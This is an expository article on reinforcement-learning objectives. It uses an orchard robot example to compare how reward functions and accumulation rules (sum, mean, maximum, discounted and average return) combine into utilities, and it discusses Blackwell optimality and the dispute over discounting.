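# Splitting a utility over behaviour into a reward function and an accumulation rule

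## Utility, reward and accumulation: the three functions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error, using numerical feedback. Decision theory is the study of choice under uncertainty. Both describe an agent's goal with numbers. Decision theorists usually assign one number, a utility, to a whole outcome, while reinforcement learning researchers usually assign a number, a reward, to each step of behaviour and then combine the rewards by some rule, most often addition. The goal then depends on both the rewards and the rule, so the same rewards can describe a different goal under a new rule, and changing the rewards can sometimes undo the effect of changing the rule.

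### From steps to a single number

Suppose an agent acts in discrete steps. At step t the world is in a state s_t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the world moves to a next state s_{t+1}, which may depend partly on chance. The running example is a robot that picks apples in an orchard. The state consists of the robot's position and the number of apples it carries, and its actions are picking and walking.

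A *behaviour trace* is the full sequence of states and actions (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2 and so on), which may end or go on for ever. Many papers call this a "trajectory" or "history". Some, such as *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021), build the sequence from what the agent observes, because the agent may not see the state itself. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, possibly at random. The simplest policies use only the current state, while those of Lu and colleagues may use the whole history.

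A *utility function* U takes a whole trace and gives it one number, higher for better traces. The definition doesn't require U to be built from smaller pieces. The owner of the orchard might give 10 to every trace that ends with a full crate before dark and 0 to all the others. For serious tasks, U is hard to write down. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what might go into the utility of a single drive: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. The designer has to measure each of these and combine them into one real number.

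A *reward function* R assigns a number to each step, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. For the robot, R could be the number of apples it picks in that step. Van Roy's lecture notes *Objectives* (2025) contain several examples, which differ considerably in how much feedback they give along the way. In a queueing system, the reward at every step can be minus the number of customers waiting. In the video game Tetris, it can be the number of rows that a move clears, or it can be zero until the game ends and then a very large penalty. For a language model that solves a mathematical problem in several steps, the reward is zero except at the last step of a correct solution.

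An *accumulation function* A takes the list of rewards, in order, and turns it into one number. Van Roy introduces it as "an operation that combines them" and discusses the total, the discounted sum and the average. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) covers other rules, such as a discounted maximum and the Sharpe ratio, a measure from finance that divides the mean of a series by its standard deviation.

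Applying R at each step and then A to the results gives the *return function* G:

G(trace) = A(R(step 0), R(step 1), R(step 2), …)

The pair (R, A) is a *split*, and it represents the utility function U when G(trace) = U(trace) on every trace. A receives only the rewards, not the states or actions behind them, so two traces with the same rewards get the same return whatever A is. If the owner minds broken branches but R counts only apples, no accumulation function can account for the branches.

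### Rewards with and without memory

The apple count is a *memoryless* (or Markov) reward, which means that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A *history-dependent* reward can depend on everything in the trace up to the current step. For example, a reward of one point for each tree that the robot visits for the first time is history-dependent, because the robot's position and load do not show where it has already been.

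Whether a reward needs memory therefore depends on what the state contains. Once the state includes a list of visited trees, the first-visit reward is memoryless. Adding memory to the state is called *state augmentation*. The added memory can be large. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) consider a reward equal to the change in utility when one more step is added to the history. They point out that computing this reward generally requires complete memory of the history. A limited agent, or a limited outside observer, may be unable to do this.

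Lu and colleagues define the reward function to take the past history, the new action and the new observation, so rewards can depend on history. Other papers require memoryless rewards without much comment. A claim that "reward" can or cannot express some goal may therefore be true under one of these definitions and false under the other.

### One trace, four returns

Let the robot pick one apple at step 0, walk to a distant tree at step 1 and pick four apples at step 2. The rewards are 1, 0, 4. Four common accumulation functions then give (own working):

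- sum: 1 + 0 + 4 = 5
- mean: 5/3
- maximum: 4
- discounted return with γ = 1/2: 1 + (1/2)·0 + (1/4)·4 = 2

The *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and the discounting rule multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. On a finite trace, the average return is the mean reward. On endless traces, a plain sum of rewards can be infinite, and the discounted and average returns must be defined more carefully.

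A single trace shows that the numbers differ, which by itself might be harmless. Two more traces show that the goals differ too. In one, the robot picks two apples at each of three steps. In the other, it picks three apples at step 0 and the trace ends.

| Trace | Rewards | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Discounted, γ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant tree | 1, 0, 4 | 5 | 5/3 | 4 | 2 |
| Steady picking | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
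| Early finish | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The sum ranks steady picking first and the early finish last. The mean ranks the early finish first and the distant tree last. The maximum ranks the distant tree first and steady picking last. The discounted return ranks steady picking first, as the sum does, but puts the early finish above the distant tree. The four rules produce four different rankings from the same reward function, so the reward function alone does not specify a goal. An owner who wants as many apples as possible, one who pays for the robot by the step, one who wants a record haul and one who needs apples soon could all write down the same R.

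### From traces to policies

A return belongs to one trace, but a designer has to choose a policy before knowing which trace it will produce. When chance plays a part, one policy can produce many traces. The usual solution is to take the expected return, which Knox and colleagues write as J(π) = E[G(τ)], where π is the policy and τ a trace that it generates. They note that J is not directly observable. The mean of G over repeated runs of the policy is an unbiased estimate of J.

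Suppose that the distant tree carries four apples half of the time and none otherwise (own working again). Walking there yields the rewards 1, 0, 4 or 1, 0, 0 with equal probability. The sums are 5 and 1, so the expected sum is 3. The maxima are 4 and 1, so the expected maximum is 2.5. For the maximum, it matters that accumulation comes before the expectation. Averaging the rewards at each step first gives 1, 0, 2, whose maximum is 2, not 2.5. The sum is still 3, and the order makes no difference to the sum or the discounted return on traces like these.

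The example also shows why a split has to match U's numbers and not just its ranking of traces. The early finish has a certain sum of 3, so an owner who goes by the expected sum is indifferent between finishing early and walking to the distant tree. Squaring every return preserves the order of all traces with non-negative sums, including the three in the table, but the early finish is now worth 9 and the gamble (25 + 1)/2 = 13, so the owner prefers the gamble. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes no choice between policies. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Bowling and colleagues restate for histories, says that preferences of the kind it covers determine a utility function exactly up to such changes.

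### The reward hypothesis

A reward function does not state a goal without an accumulation rule, yet most papers do not argue for the rule they use, in large part because of a well-known conjecture called the *reward hypothesis*. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits it to the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...".

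In the wording of the hypothesis, the scalar signal is the output of R, the cumulative sum is A, and the expected value extends the evaluation from traces to policies. The hypothesis fixes A and leaves only R for the designer to choose. The sum became the default because anyone who accepts the hypothesis can design a goal by designing a reward function, without considering the accumulation rule. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) adopt summed reward in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* because it is so common in the field, though they acknowledge that its generality is disputed.

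Bowling and colleagues take "sum" to include plain totals, discounted sums and average reward, by allowing the discount to vary from step to step. It does not include the maximum of the apple counts. The hypothesis does not hold for every preference between traces, but Bowling and colleagues give axioms under which it does. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from preferences without memory and derives a similar form, in which each transition's reward is added to the future return multiplied by a factor.

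### What different fields call these objects

Several disciplines developed and named the same functions independently. The table follows Knox and colleagues' comparison and adds "value" from Lu and colleagues. A dash means the comparison has no entry.

| Field | Number for a step | Number for a trace | Number for a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | reward | return | expected return, value |
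| Utility theory | – | utility | expected utility |
| Motion planning and control theory | cost | cost | cost |
| Evolutionary algorithms | – | fitness | fitness |
| Optimisation | – | objective | objective |

Cost is a quantity to minimise, so it is reward or return with the sign reversed. It is the most ambiguous word in the table because it can apply to a step, a trace or a policy. Researchers who train systems to predict the accumulated amount of some signal other than reward, such as sensor readings, call the per-step signal a *cumulant*.

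The words "utility" and "reward" need the most caution because sources use them differently. Knox and colleagues use "utility function" for the score of a whole trace, and explain that they avoid "return function" because it is not a common concept. Van Roy uses "utility function" in the economist's sense, for a concave function of what an investor consumes in a single step, and its output is a reward. In the online essay *Utility versus Reward function*, a reward function takes the history of actions and observations so far, and a utility function takes a state of the world. Each "world" in the essay includes the agent's full history of observations, so such a utility can depend on everything in the trace and on facts outside it. The essay associates utility functions with AI safety groups and reward functions with reinforcement learning, which partly explains why researchers in the two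 fields can misunderstand each other.

Other authors do not separate the terms. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, lists value functions, objective functions, loss functions, reward functions and preference orderings as equivalents of utility functions. That is probably good enough for an argument about whether any single measure can capture competing objectives. It is too coarse to distinguish R from G, because the reward at step 2 of the robot's trip is 4 and the return of the trip may be 5, 5/3 or 2.

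The accumulation function has the least settled name of the three. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* calls it an aggregation function, a term that other writers use for the treatment of uncertainty. Harwood and colleagues use "value function" for any way of accumulating reward over several steps, but in most of reinforcement learning a value function gives the expected return from a given state under a given policy.

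The same return function can be split into a reward function and an accumulation rule in more than one way. The owner who wants a record haul scores the trip 1, 0, 4 by its maximum, which is 4. Another owner might reward the robot at each step only for the amount by which its haul beats the best so far, starting from zero. The rewards are then 1, 0, 3, and their sum is also 4. The two owners use different reward functions and different rules, but they give the same score to this trace and every other one (own working). This raises the question of what the pair contains beyond the return function. Knox and colleagues judge, by their own account subjectively, that the consequences of a trace-level utility function are easier to analyse than those of a reward function. If they are right, we also need a reason to use a pair at all.

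## How discounted return and average return combine rewards

The orchard traces so far lasted at most three steps, but many tasks, called *continuing* tasks, have no natural end. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre. Most work on continuing tasks combines their unending rewards using either the discounted return or the average return. These two rules can rank the same pair of policies in opposite orders.

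### Formulas and limits

Write r_t for the reward at step t. The discounted return of an endless trace is

G_γ = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + γ³·r_3 + …

and the average return is the limit of the running mean,

G_avg = lim (r_0 + r_1 + … + r_{T−1}) / T as T grows without bound.

The plain sum usually fails on endless traces. A robot that picks an apple at every step has an infinite total, and so does one that picks an apple every thousand steps. Van Roy objects to the plain sum because a great many traces score plus infinity, so the score no longer separates good traces from mediocre ones. Other traces have no total. For example, if the rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

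Discounting makes the sum finite as long as the rewards are bounded. If no reward is larger in size than M, the discounted return is at most MS in size, where S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying S by γ removes its first term, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). The return therefore lies between −M/(1−γ) and M/(1−γ). Without a bound on the rewards, the discounted sum can be infinite. For example, with γ = 1/2 and rewards 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every step adds exactly 1 to the sum (own working).

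The quantity 1/(1−γ) is called the *horizon*. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. It equals the total weight across all steps, so a constant reward of 1 per step has a discounted return equal to its plain sum over that many steps. Steps beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, the steps after the first ten carry 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the total weight. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, bound the return remaining after n steps by γ^n·M/(1−γ), where M bounds the size of each reward. This bound falls below 1% of the largest possible return after 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 steps at γ = 0.99 (own working from their bound).

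The average return has a different difficulty, because the running mean may never settle. Take a trace with one reward of 1, then two rewards of 0, four of 1, eight of 0, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The running mean is exactly 1/3 at the end of each block of zeros and approaches 2/3 at the ends of the blocks of ones, so it has no limit. The usual solution is to use the *lower limit* (liminf), which is the largest number c such that the running mean eventually stays above every number smaller than c. In this example the lower limit is 1/3, while the upper limit is 2/3. The lower limit always exists for bounded rewards, and it is a cautious choice because it scores the trace by the lowest level to which the running mean keeps returning.

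With the lower limit, as with the maximum in the apple example, taking the expectation before accumulating the rewards can give a different result from taking it afterwards. Suppose a fair coin decides between the trace just described and the same trace with the 0s and 1s swapped. Each trace has a lower limit of 1/3, so the expected return is 1/3. But the expected reward at every step is 1/2, so the long-run mean of the expected rewards is also 1/2 (own working).

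For many purposes this complication does not arise. Van Roy notes that the limit exists when the environment has finitely many states and the policy is *stationary*, meaning that its choices depend on the current state but not on the time. The doubling blocks do not meet these conditions, because an agent must count steps to produce them. When the conditions do hold, (1−γ)G_γ approaches the average return as γ approaches 1.

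### How much the beginning counts

The average return does not depend on the rewards from any finite number of initial steps. If two traces have the same rewards after the first k steps, and their totals over those k steps differ by D, then their means over the first T steps differ by D/T for T ≥ k, which goes to zero as T grows. A robot that picks a million apples on its first step and none afterwards has an average return of 0.

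Discounting puts most of the weight on early steps. The first n steps receive 1 − γ^n of the total weight, which at γ = 0.9 is 90% after 22 steps. A lasting improvement that starts late therefore adds almost nothing to the discounted return. With the same γ, one extra apple at every step from step 100 onwards adds 0.9^100 × 10, or about 0.0003, to the discounted return, but adds 1 to the average return (own working).

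Both properties can be faults. Van Roy uses Tetris to illustrate the problem with the average. If every game eventually ends, every policy has an average return of zero, however many rows it clears first. Dewanto and Gallagher suggest modelling the game as repeating. When a game ends, the environment moves to a reset state and then, with a reward of 0, back to a starting position. They tested this on two tasks that end, using two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. One version maximised the total reward of the original task, and the other maximised the average reward of the repeating task. Both reached the same performance, but the average-reward version reached it faster.

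Dewanto and Gallagher conclude that the conversion is sound, but it can change the goal. In the orchard, finishing early earned 3 apples in one step, and steady picking earned 6 in three. Adding one step for the reset gives both the same average, 3/2 and 6/4 apples per step, although steady picking earns twice the total (own working). The conversion doesn't change the goal when an episode's length determines its total reward, as in a task that deducts one point per move until the agent reaches a target.

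### Two loops with opposite rankings

Now suppose the robot works forever from a gate between two rows of trees. Each trip to a row takes two steps and ends back at the gate. In the near row, the robot picks one apple on the way out and none on the way back. In the far row, it picks none on the way out and two on the way back. Always choosing the near row gives rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while always choosing the far row gives 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on.

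The averages are 1/2 and 1, so the far row is better by the average return. The discounted returns from the gate are

near row: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1−γ²)

far row: 2γ + 2γ³ + 2γ⁵ + … = 2γ/(1−γ²).

The far row has the higher discounted return only when 2γ > 1, that is, when γ > 1/2. At γ = 0.4 the near row has the higher return, so the robot forever collects half as many apples as it could. Naik and colleagues use a similar example, in which one action gives a reward of 1 at once and the other gives 2 after five steps. The threshold rises with the delay. In loops of equal length, a five-step wait raises it from 1/2 to the fifth root of 1/2, about 0.87 (own working).

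### Discounted value averaged over the long run

The discounted return above is measured from the gate, but a robot that works for ever spends half its time elsewhere. One might prefer to measure the discounted value from every state the robot visits and average the results. This average equals the average reward multiplied by a constant.

Fix a stationary policy in an environment with finitely many states. Let d(s) be the long-run share of steps that the agent spends in state s, r(s) the expected reward there, and P(s, s′) the probability that the next state is s′. Let v(s) be the expected discounted return from s. It consists of the immediate reward and the discounted value of whatever comes next:

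v(s) = r(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s, s′) v(s′).

Multiply both sides by d(s) and add up over all states. Call the left-hand side V. The first term on the right becomes Σ d(s) r(s), which is the average reward g. In the second term, Σ_s d(s) P(s, s′) is the share of steps on which the agent arrives in s′. In the long run this equals d(s′), because the agent enters each state as often as it is in it. The second term is therefore γV, and

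V = g + γV, so V = g/(1−γ).

Dewanto and Gallagher give this derivation and trace the identity to 1994 work by Singh and colleagues. It holds for every discount factor, not only those near 1. Each reward counts at full weight from the state in which the agent receives it, with weight γ from the state before, with weight γ² from the state before that, and so on, so every reward has the same total weight, 1/(1−γ). Naik and colleagues point out that the shape of the discounting makes no difference as long as the weights do not depend on the state and have a finite sum. Hyperbolic discounting fails this condition because its weights fall roughly as 1/t, so their sum is infinite.

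On each of the two loops, d gives half the weight to the gate and half to whichever end of the row the robot uses. The values are as follows (own working).

| Discount factor | Discounted value | Near row | Far row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | from the gate | 5.26 | 9.47 |
| 0.9 | from the end of the row | 4.74 | 10.53 |
| 0.9 | mean of the two | 5 | 10 |
| 0.4 | from the gate | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | from the end of the row | 0.48 | 2.38 |
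| 0.4 | mean of the two | 0.83 | 1.67 |

At γ = 0.9, the mean discounted return is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the near row and 1/0.1 = 10 for the far row, consistent with the identity. The far row's return from the gate is also higher. At γ = 0.4, the near row has the higher return from the gate, but the far row still has the higher mean.

At γ = 0.4, always choosing the near row gives a higher discounted return from every state, including the end of the far row. A robot that starts there picks two apples on its way back under either policy, but its return is higher if it then chooses the near row (2.48 against 2.38). The mean still favours the far row because it weights each state by how often the policy visits it. Only the policy that keeps going to the far row spends half its time at the far end, where two apples are one step away.

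### Blackwell optimality and the transient term

In the loop example, every discount factor above 1/2 gives the same best policy as the average return. David Blackwell showed in 1962 that something similar holds in general. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if, for some critical discount factor below 1 and all larger ones, it has the highest discounted value from every state. Such a policy exists whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite and the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the loop example, the critical discount factor is 1/2.

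An expansion of the discounted value explains the result. For a stationary policy in a finite environment,

v_γ(s) = g(s)/(1−γ) + b(s) + e(s, γ),

where g(s) is the average reward from s and the error e(s, γ) goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The middle term b(s), called the *bias*, is the transient term. It measures how far the rewards run ahead of or behind their long-run average. If the agent can end up in separate parts of the environment that it never leaves, g depends on the starting state. Otherwise it is the same number everywhere.

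From the gate, the expansion gives (own working)

near row: (1/2)/(1−γ) + 1/(2(1+γ)), with bias 1/4

far row: 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1+γ), with bias −1/2.

The near row has the better transient term because its apple comes first. As γ approaches 1, this advantage stays below 3/2, while the far row's advantage in the first term, (1/2)/(1−γ), grows without limit. The two advantages are equal at γ = 1/2. Similarly, with finitely many states and actions, if any two stationary policies differ in average reward, the one with the higher average has the higher discounted return once γ is large enough. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore always has the highest possible average reward.

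A policy with the highest average need not be Blackwell optimal, because several policies can share that average. Suppose a robot receives rewards of 2, 0, 0 and so on under one policy, and 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on under another. Both policies average zero and have the same total reward, but the first has a discounted return of 2 and the second of 1 + γ, so only the first can be Blackwell optimal. Van Roy uses the bias to break ties between policies with equal averages. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a series of such criteria, due to Veinott, that compare the average first, then the bias, then further terms of the expansion until only the Blackwell-optimal policies remain. The two policies in the robot example also have equal biases, but they differ in the next term.

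Policies can tie on average return even in *recurrent* environments, where every policy keeps returning to every state. Dewanto and Gallagher also maintain that the average alone is enough in these environments, but this holds only if such ties do not matter. Suppose that in state X one action gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to state Y with probability 0.5, while another gives 0.9 and leads to Y with probability 0.1. Otherwise the agent stays in X. State Y gives a reward of 2 and leads back to X. A policy that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second both average exactly 1, and both keep visiting both states. At γ = 0.99, however, their discounted values from X are 99.67 and 99.91, and the second policy's value remains higher as γ approaches 1 (own working).

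The critical discount factor is hard to find. It depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which a learning agent does not know in advance. Dewanto and Gallagher report that it is difficult to determine even with complete knowledge of the environment. In their grid-navigation experiment, it was about 0.83. Q-learning settled on worse policies with a lower discount factor and learned more slowly with a higher one. In other families of tasks, the critical value changed with the number of states and with a constant in the reward function, so a value that works for one task may fail on a slightly larger version of it.

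### The discount factor as a chance of survival

So far γ has been a weight, but it can also be read as a probability. Suppose that after each step the robot breaks down for good with probability 1−γ, regardless of what it has done. It is still working at step t, and so collects the reward r_t, with probability γ^t. Its expected total of undiscounted rewards is therefore r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 and so on, which is the discounted return. The horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the robot's mean lifetime in steps.

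This makes the choice at γ = 0.4 seem more reasonable. A robot with a 60% chance of breaking down after every step lasts 1.67 steps on average. The far row offers two apples with probability 0.4, or 0.8 apples on average, while the near row offers one apple for certain. But the owner of a robot that lasts for years has no such reason to use γ = 0.4.

The survival reading requires a constant risk. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a single γ may be inaccurate if termination depends on the state or the action. If the far row has steep ground where robots tend to fall, the owner needs a lower survival probability there than at the gate. The reading also doesn't cover impatience, which is a different reason to discount with the same formula. A person may prefer an apple today to one tomorrow even if they are certain to be alive on both days.

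### The dispute over continuing tasks

Dewanto and Gallagher separate discount factors that belong to the task from artificial ones. A discount factor belongs to the task if it represents a real risk of termination or a rate of interest. For example, γ = 0.95 per year corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ, or about 5.3%. Designers add artificial discount factors to keep the sum finite or to make learning easier. The dispute is mostly about artificial discounting in tasks that never end.

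Naik and colleagues, who include Richard Sutton, one of the originators of the reward hypothesis, argue that discounted learning in such tasks is not an optimisation problem in the usual sense. An optimisation problem needs a single number for each policy, but the usual definition calls a policy optimal if it has the highest discounted value from every state. Such a policy always exists when the agent can store a separate choice for each state. Large systems cannot do this, so they use *function approximation*, in which a formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, covers all the states. The formula may be unable to represent the optimal policy, and there may be no policy among those it can represent that has the highest value from every state.

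Suppose a robot walks back and forth between two trees that look identical to its camera, so it has to pick from the same branch, left or right, on both (own working). The left branch holds 1 apple on the first tree and none on the second, while the right branch holds none on the first and 3 on the second. Under discounted return with γ = 0.2, left is better starting from the first tree (1.04 against 0.63) and right is better starting from the second (3.13 against 0.21), so neither policy is better from both. The average return is 0.5 for left and 1.5 for right from either tree, so right is better wherever the robot starts.

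One reply is to combine the values of different states into a weighted mean, and Naik and colleagues consider several weightings. They think that weighting by the starting states gives too much importance to the early part of an endless life, since the agent may never see those states again. Weighting states by how often the policy visits them in the long run gives g/(1−γ), by the identity above, so the discount factor no longer affects the ranking. Following Sutton and Barto's textbook, they conclude that γ would then be a setting of the learning algorithm and not part of the goal. Any other fixed weights require someone to tell the agent which states matter, which the original task does not specify.

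Despite this identity, Q-learning and similar methods can still fail to maximise the long-run mean, because they choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state. At the gate with γ = 0.4, they choose the near row, even though the far row has the higher long-run mean.

One could also raise γ towards 1, but the critical value is unknown and learning tends to become unstable. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the objections about starting states and function approximation, and adds that learning with a high γ works best when *action gaps* are large. An action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. On the loops, visiting the near row once and then the far row for ever has a value 2γ − 1 lower than visiting the far row throughout. At γ = 0.99 the gap is 0.98, while the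 value of the far row throughout is 99.5 (own working). An approximation error of 1% could therefore lead to choosing the wrong row.

If the goal is a return on whole traces, though, the title of Naik and colleagues' paper is too strong. Every trace has a first step, so each policy has a single expected discounted return from the starting state, whether or not a neural network can represent the best policy. Dewanto and Gallagher write the objective of one large family of discounted methods this way. The real disagreement is about whether early rewards should count more. It is hard to see why they should for a packet router that will run for years, but it makes sense for a machine that may soon be switched off, since its early steps may be most of its run.

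The case for discounting rests partly on convergence. Many algorithms start from a guess and repeatedly replace each state's value with its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ, so the values converge from any starting guess. Dewanto and Gallagher, citing Mahadevan's 1996 survey of average-reward learning, note that there is no such guarantee without discounting. In the near loop, for example, if we subtract the average of 1/2 from each reward and start both states at zero, the first round gives 1/2 for the gate and −1/2 for the end of the row, the second returns both to zero, and the values alternate for ever (own working). With discounting, convergence slows as γ approaches 1, where discounting comes closest to the average. Reducing an error to a tenth takes 22 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 230 at γ = 0.99.

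Discounting has other practical merits. The same theory applies whether or not the environment has separate parts that an agent cannot leave, whereas simple average-reward methods assume that it has none. A shorter horizon also makes estimates from random samples less variable, but introduces a systematic error. Dewanto and Gallagher list partial substitutes for these merits, such as methods that subtract the value of a reference state in each round, and favour maximising the average directly. They add that researchers who train with a discount factor usually report undiscounted totals over episodes of fixed length, which are closer to the average return than to the discounted objective. However, average-reward methods are less developed. *RVI-SAC* (2024), which extends one of them to deep neural networks, acknowledges that there are fewer theoretical studies of average-reward learning than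 of discounted learning.

The objections to artificial discounting don't apply to an owner who really does prefer apples sooner. The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the first axioms for discounted utility over time in 1960, and for goals that satisfy such axioms, the discount factor is part of the preference. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that nobody has established that a constant factor suits goals in general, and proposes axioms that let the factor vary with the state and action. In the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, too, the preferences determine whether the objective is discounted, average or episodic. On this view, the owner of the orchard has to decide how much a late apple is worth before anyone can say which row the robot should take.

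## Why many reward and accumulation pairs give the same return function

Suppose the owner of the orchard has decided to value late apples using a discount of γ = 1/2. Every trace now has a definite return. For example, the trip to the distant tree, with rewards 1, 0, 4, has a return of 2. The owner can still choose between different pairs of reward function and accumulation rule, because changing both together can leave every return the same.

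The table gives seven pairs that each produce a return of 2 for this trip (own working). In the formulas, r_t is the original reward, T is the number of steps in the trace, and u_t is the discounted return of the first t steps, so u_0, u_1, u_2 and u_3 are 0, 1, 1 and 2. Φ(s) is a number assigned to state s, explained under potential shaping below.

| Rewards | Accumulation rule | Reward at step t | What the reward needs besides the current transition |
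|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 4 | discounted sum | r_t | nothing |
| 2, 1, 16 | logarithm of a discounted product | 2 to the power r_t | nothing |
| 1, 0, 1 | sum | γ^t·r_t | the step number |
| 3, 0, 3 | mean | T·γ^t·r_t | the step number and the length of the trace |
| 0, 0, 2 | sum | u_T at the last step, otherwise 0 | the step number, the return so far and a sign that the trace is over |
| 1, 1, 2 | last value only | u_{t+1} | the step number and the return so far |
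| 2, 0, 0 | discounted sum | r_t + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) | nothing |

Many sets of three numbers add up to 2, so a match on one trace is little evidence that two pairs give the same return function. The formulas produce a match on every trace. For example, steady picking has rewards 2, 2, 2 and a return of 3.5. The formulas change the rewards to 2, 1, 0.5 if they are summed and to 6, 3, 1.5 if they are averaged, and the return is 3.5 in both cases.

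### Recoding rewards and moving time weights

Let f be any function that turns different rewards into different numbers, so that it has an inverse f⁻¹. Replace the reward function R with f(R), and let the new accumulation rule apply f⁻¹ to each number before it does what the old rule did:

A′(x_0, x_1, x_2, …) = A(f⁻¹(x_0), f⁻¹(x_1), f⁻¹(x_2), …).

The inverse cancels f, so the return function stays the same. In the table, f turns a reward r into 2^r, so the rewards become 2, 1, 16. The new rule raises the number at step t to the power γ^t, multiplies the results and takes the logarithm to base 2. With γ = 1/2, the product is 2 × 1 × 16^(1/4) = 4, and its logarithm is 2, the same as the original return.

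Investors use this recoding without the discount. If an investment doubles, then stays level, then grows sixteenfold, its growth factors multiply to 32, while their base-2 logarithms 1, 0 and 4 add up to 5. Both results describe the same overall growth, since 2^5 = 32.

The function f can also differ from step to step. For example, it can multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, as long as γ is not 0. The new rule divides by γ^t to undo this and then applies the old weight γ^t, which leaves a plain sum. This moves the discount from the rule into the rewards. If γ is 1/2, an apple is now worth 1 at step 0 and 1/4 at step 2, so the reward is no longer memoryless unless the state includes a clock.

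In the same way, a mean over T steps is a plain sum of r_t/T. Going from a sum to a mean requires multiplying each reward by T instead, but a clock shows only the steps taken so far. At step 0, the robot should receive three times the recoded reward if the trace will last three steps, but only the recoded reward itself if the trace will end immediately. The reward therefore depends on the future unless all traces have the same length or the state shows the length in advance. Giving a reward of (t+1)·u_{t+1} − t·u_t at step t avoids this problem, because it uses only the past. For the trip, these rewards are 1, 1 and 4, and their mean is again 2. Over any trace they add up to T·u_T, so their mean is u_T however long the trace is (own working).

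### Paying at the end or for each change in a score

The simplest way to turn a utility into rewards is to give zero reward until the last step, then a reward equal to the whole utility. The plain sum of the rewards is then the utility. Under discounting, the last reward has weight γ^(T−1), so it must equal the utility divided by that weight. The trip would need rewards of 0, 0, 8.

Alternatively, let u assign a score to every unfinished trace, starting from 0, and pay the change in the score at each step, as Bowling and colleagues do with utility. The plain sum of these payments *telescopes*, which means that each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

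(u_1 − u_0) + (u_2 − u_1) + … + (u_T − u_{T−1}) = u_T − u_0.

The rewards add up to the final score, so the designer can choose the intermediate scores freely. Scores of 1, 1, 2 give rewards of 1, 0, 1. Scores of 0, 0, 2 give a single reward at the end, and scores of 5, −3, 2 give rewards of 5, −8, 5. *Utility versus Reward function* makes the same point about its own construction, which derives rewards from the expected utility of following some fixed policy. Any policy works, and the designer can also add to the reward at one step and subtract the same amount later.

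The owner could even pay the running score itself, 1, 1, 2, with an accumulation rule that keeps only the last number.

The running score also gives the average return of an endless trace as a plain sum, if the average has a limit. The score is then the running mean, and the sum adds up its changes. Fixed weights cannot do this, because no single reward affects the average, so every weight would have to be 0. For the far row of trees, with rewards 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, the running means are 0, 1, 2/3, 1, 4/5, 1 and so on. The changes are 0, 1, −1/3, 1/3, −1/5, 1/5 and so on, and their sum converges to the average return of 1 (own working).

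Discounting breaks the cancellation. If the owner pays 1, 0, 1 for the changes in the score and then discounts, the trip gets 1.25 instead of 2. With u_0 = 0, the discounted sum of the changes is

γ^(T−1)·u_T + (1−γ)(u_1 + γu_2 + … + γ^(T−2)·u_{T−1}),

so it gives credit for a high score along the way as well as at the end. A trace whose score jumps to 1.8 and stays there gets 1.8, which beats the trip's 1.25 even though its final score is lower (own working).

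One correction is to divide the change at step t by γ^t, which restores the exact return. For the trip, this gives the original rewards 1, 0, 4. However, the rewards can become very large, since at γ = 0.9 the change is multiplied by about 38,000 after 100 steps. Another correction is to use the reward γu_{t+1} − u_t, which doesn't require tracking the time step if the state includes the score. Its discounted sum is γ^T·u_T − u_0. This only rescales the final score if all traces have the same length, but otherwise it favours short traces. At γ = 1/2, the early finish gets 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 and steady picking gets 1/8 × 3.5, or about 0.44, although steady picking has the higher return (own working).

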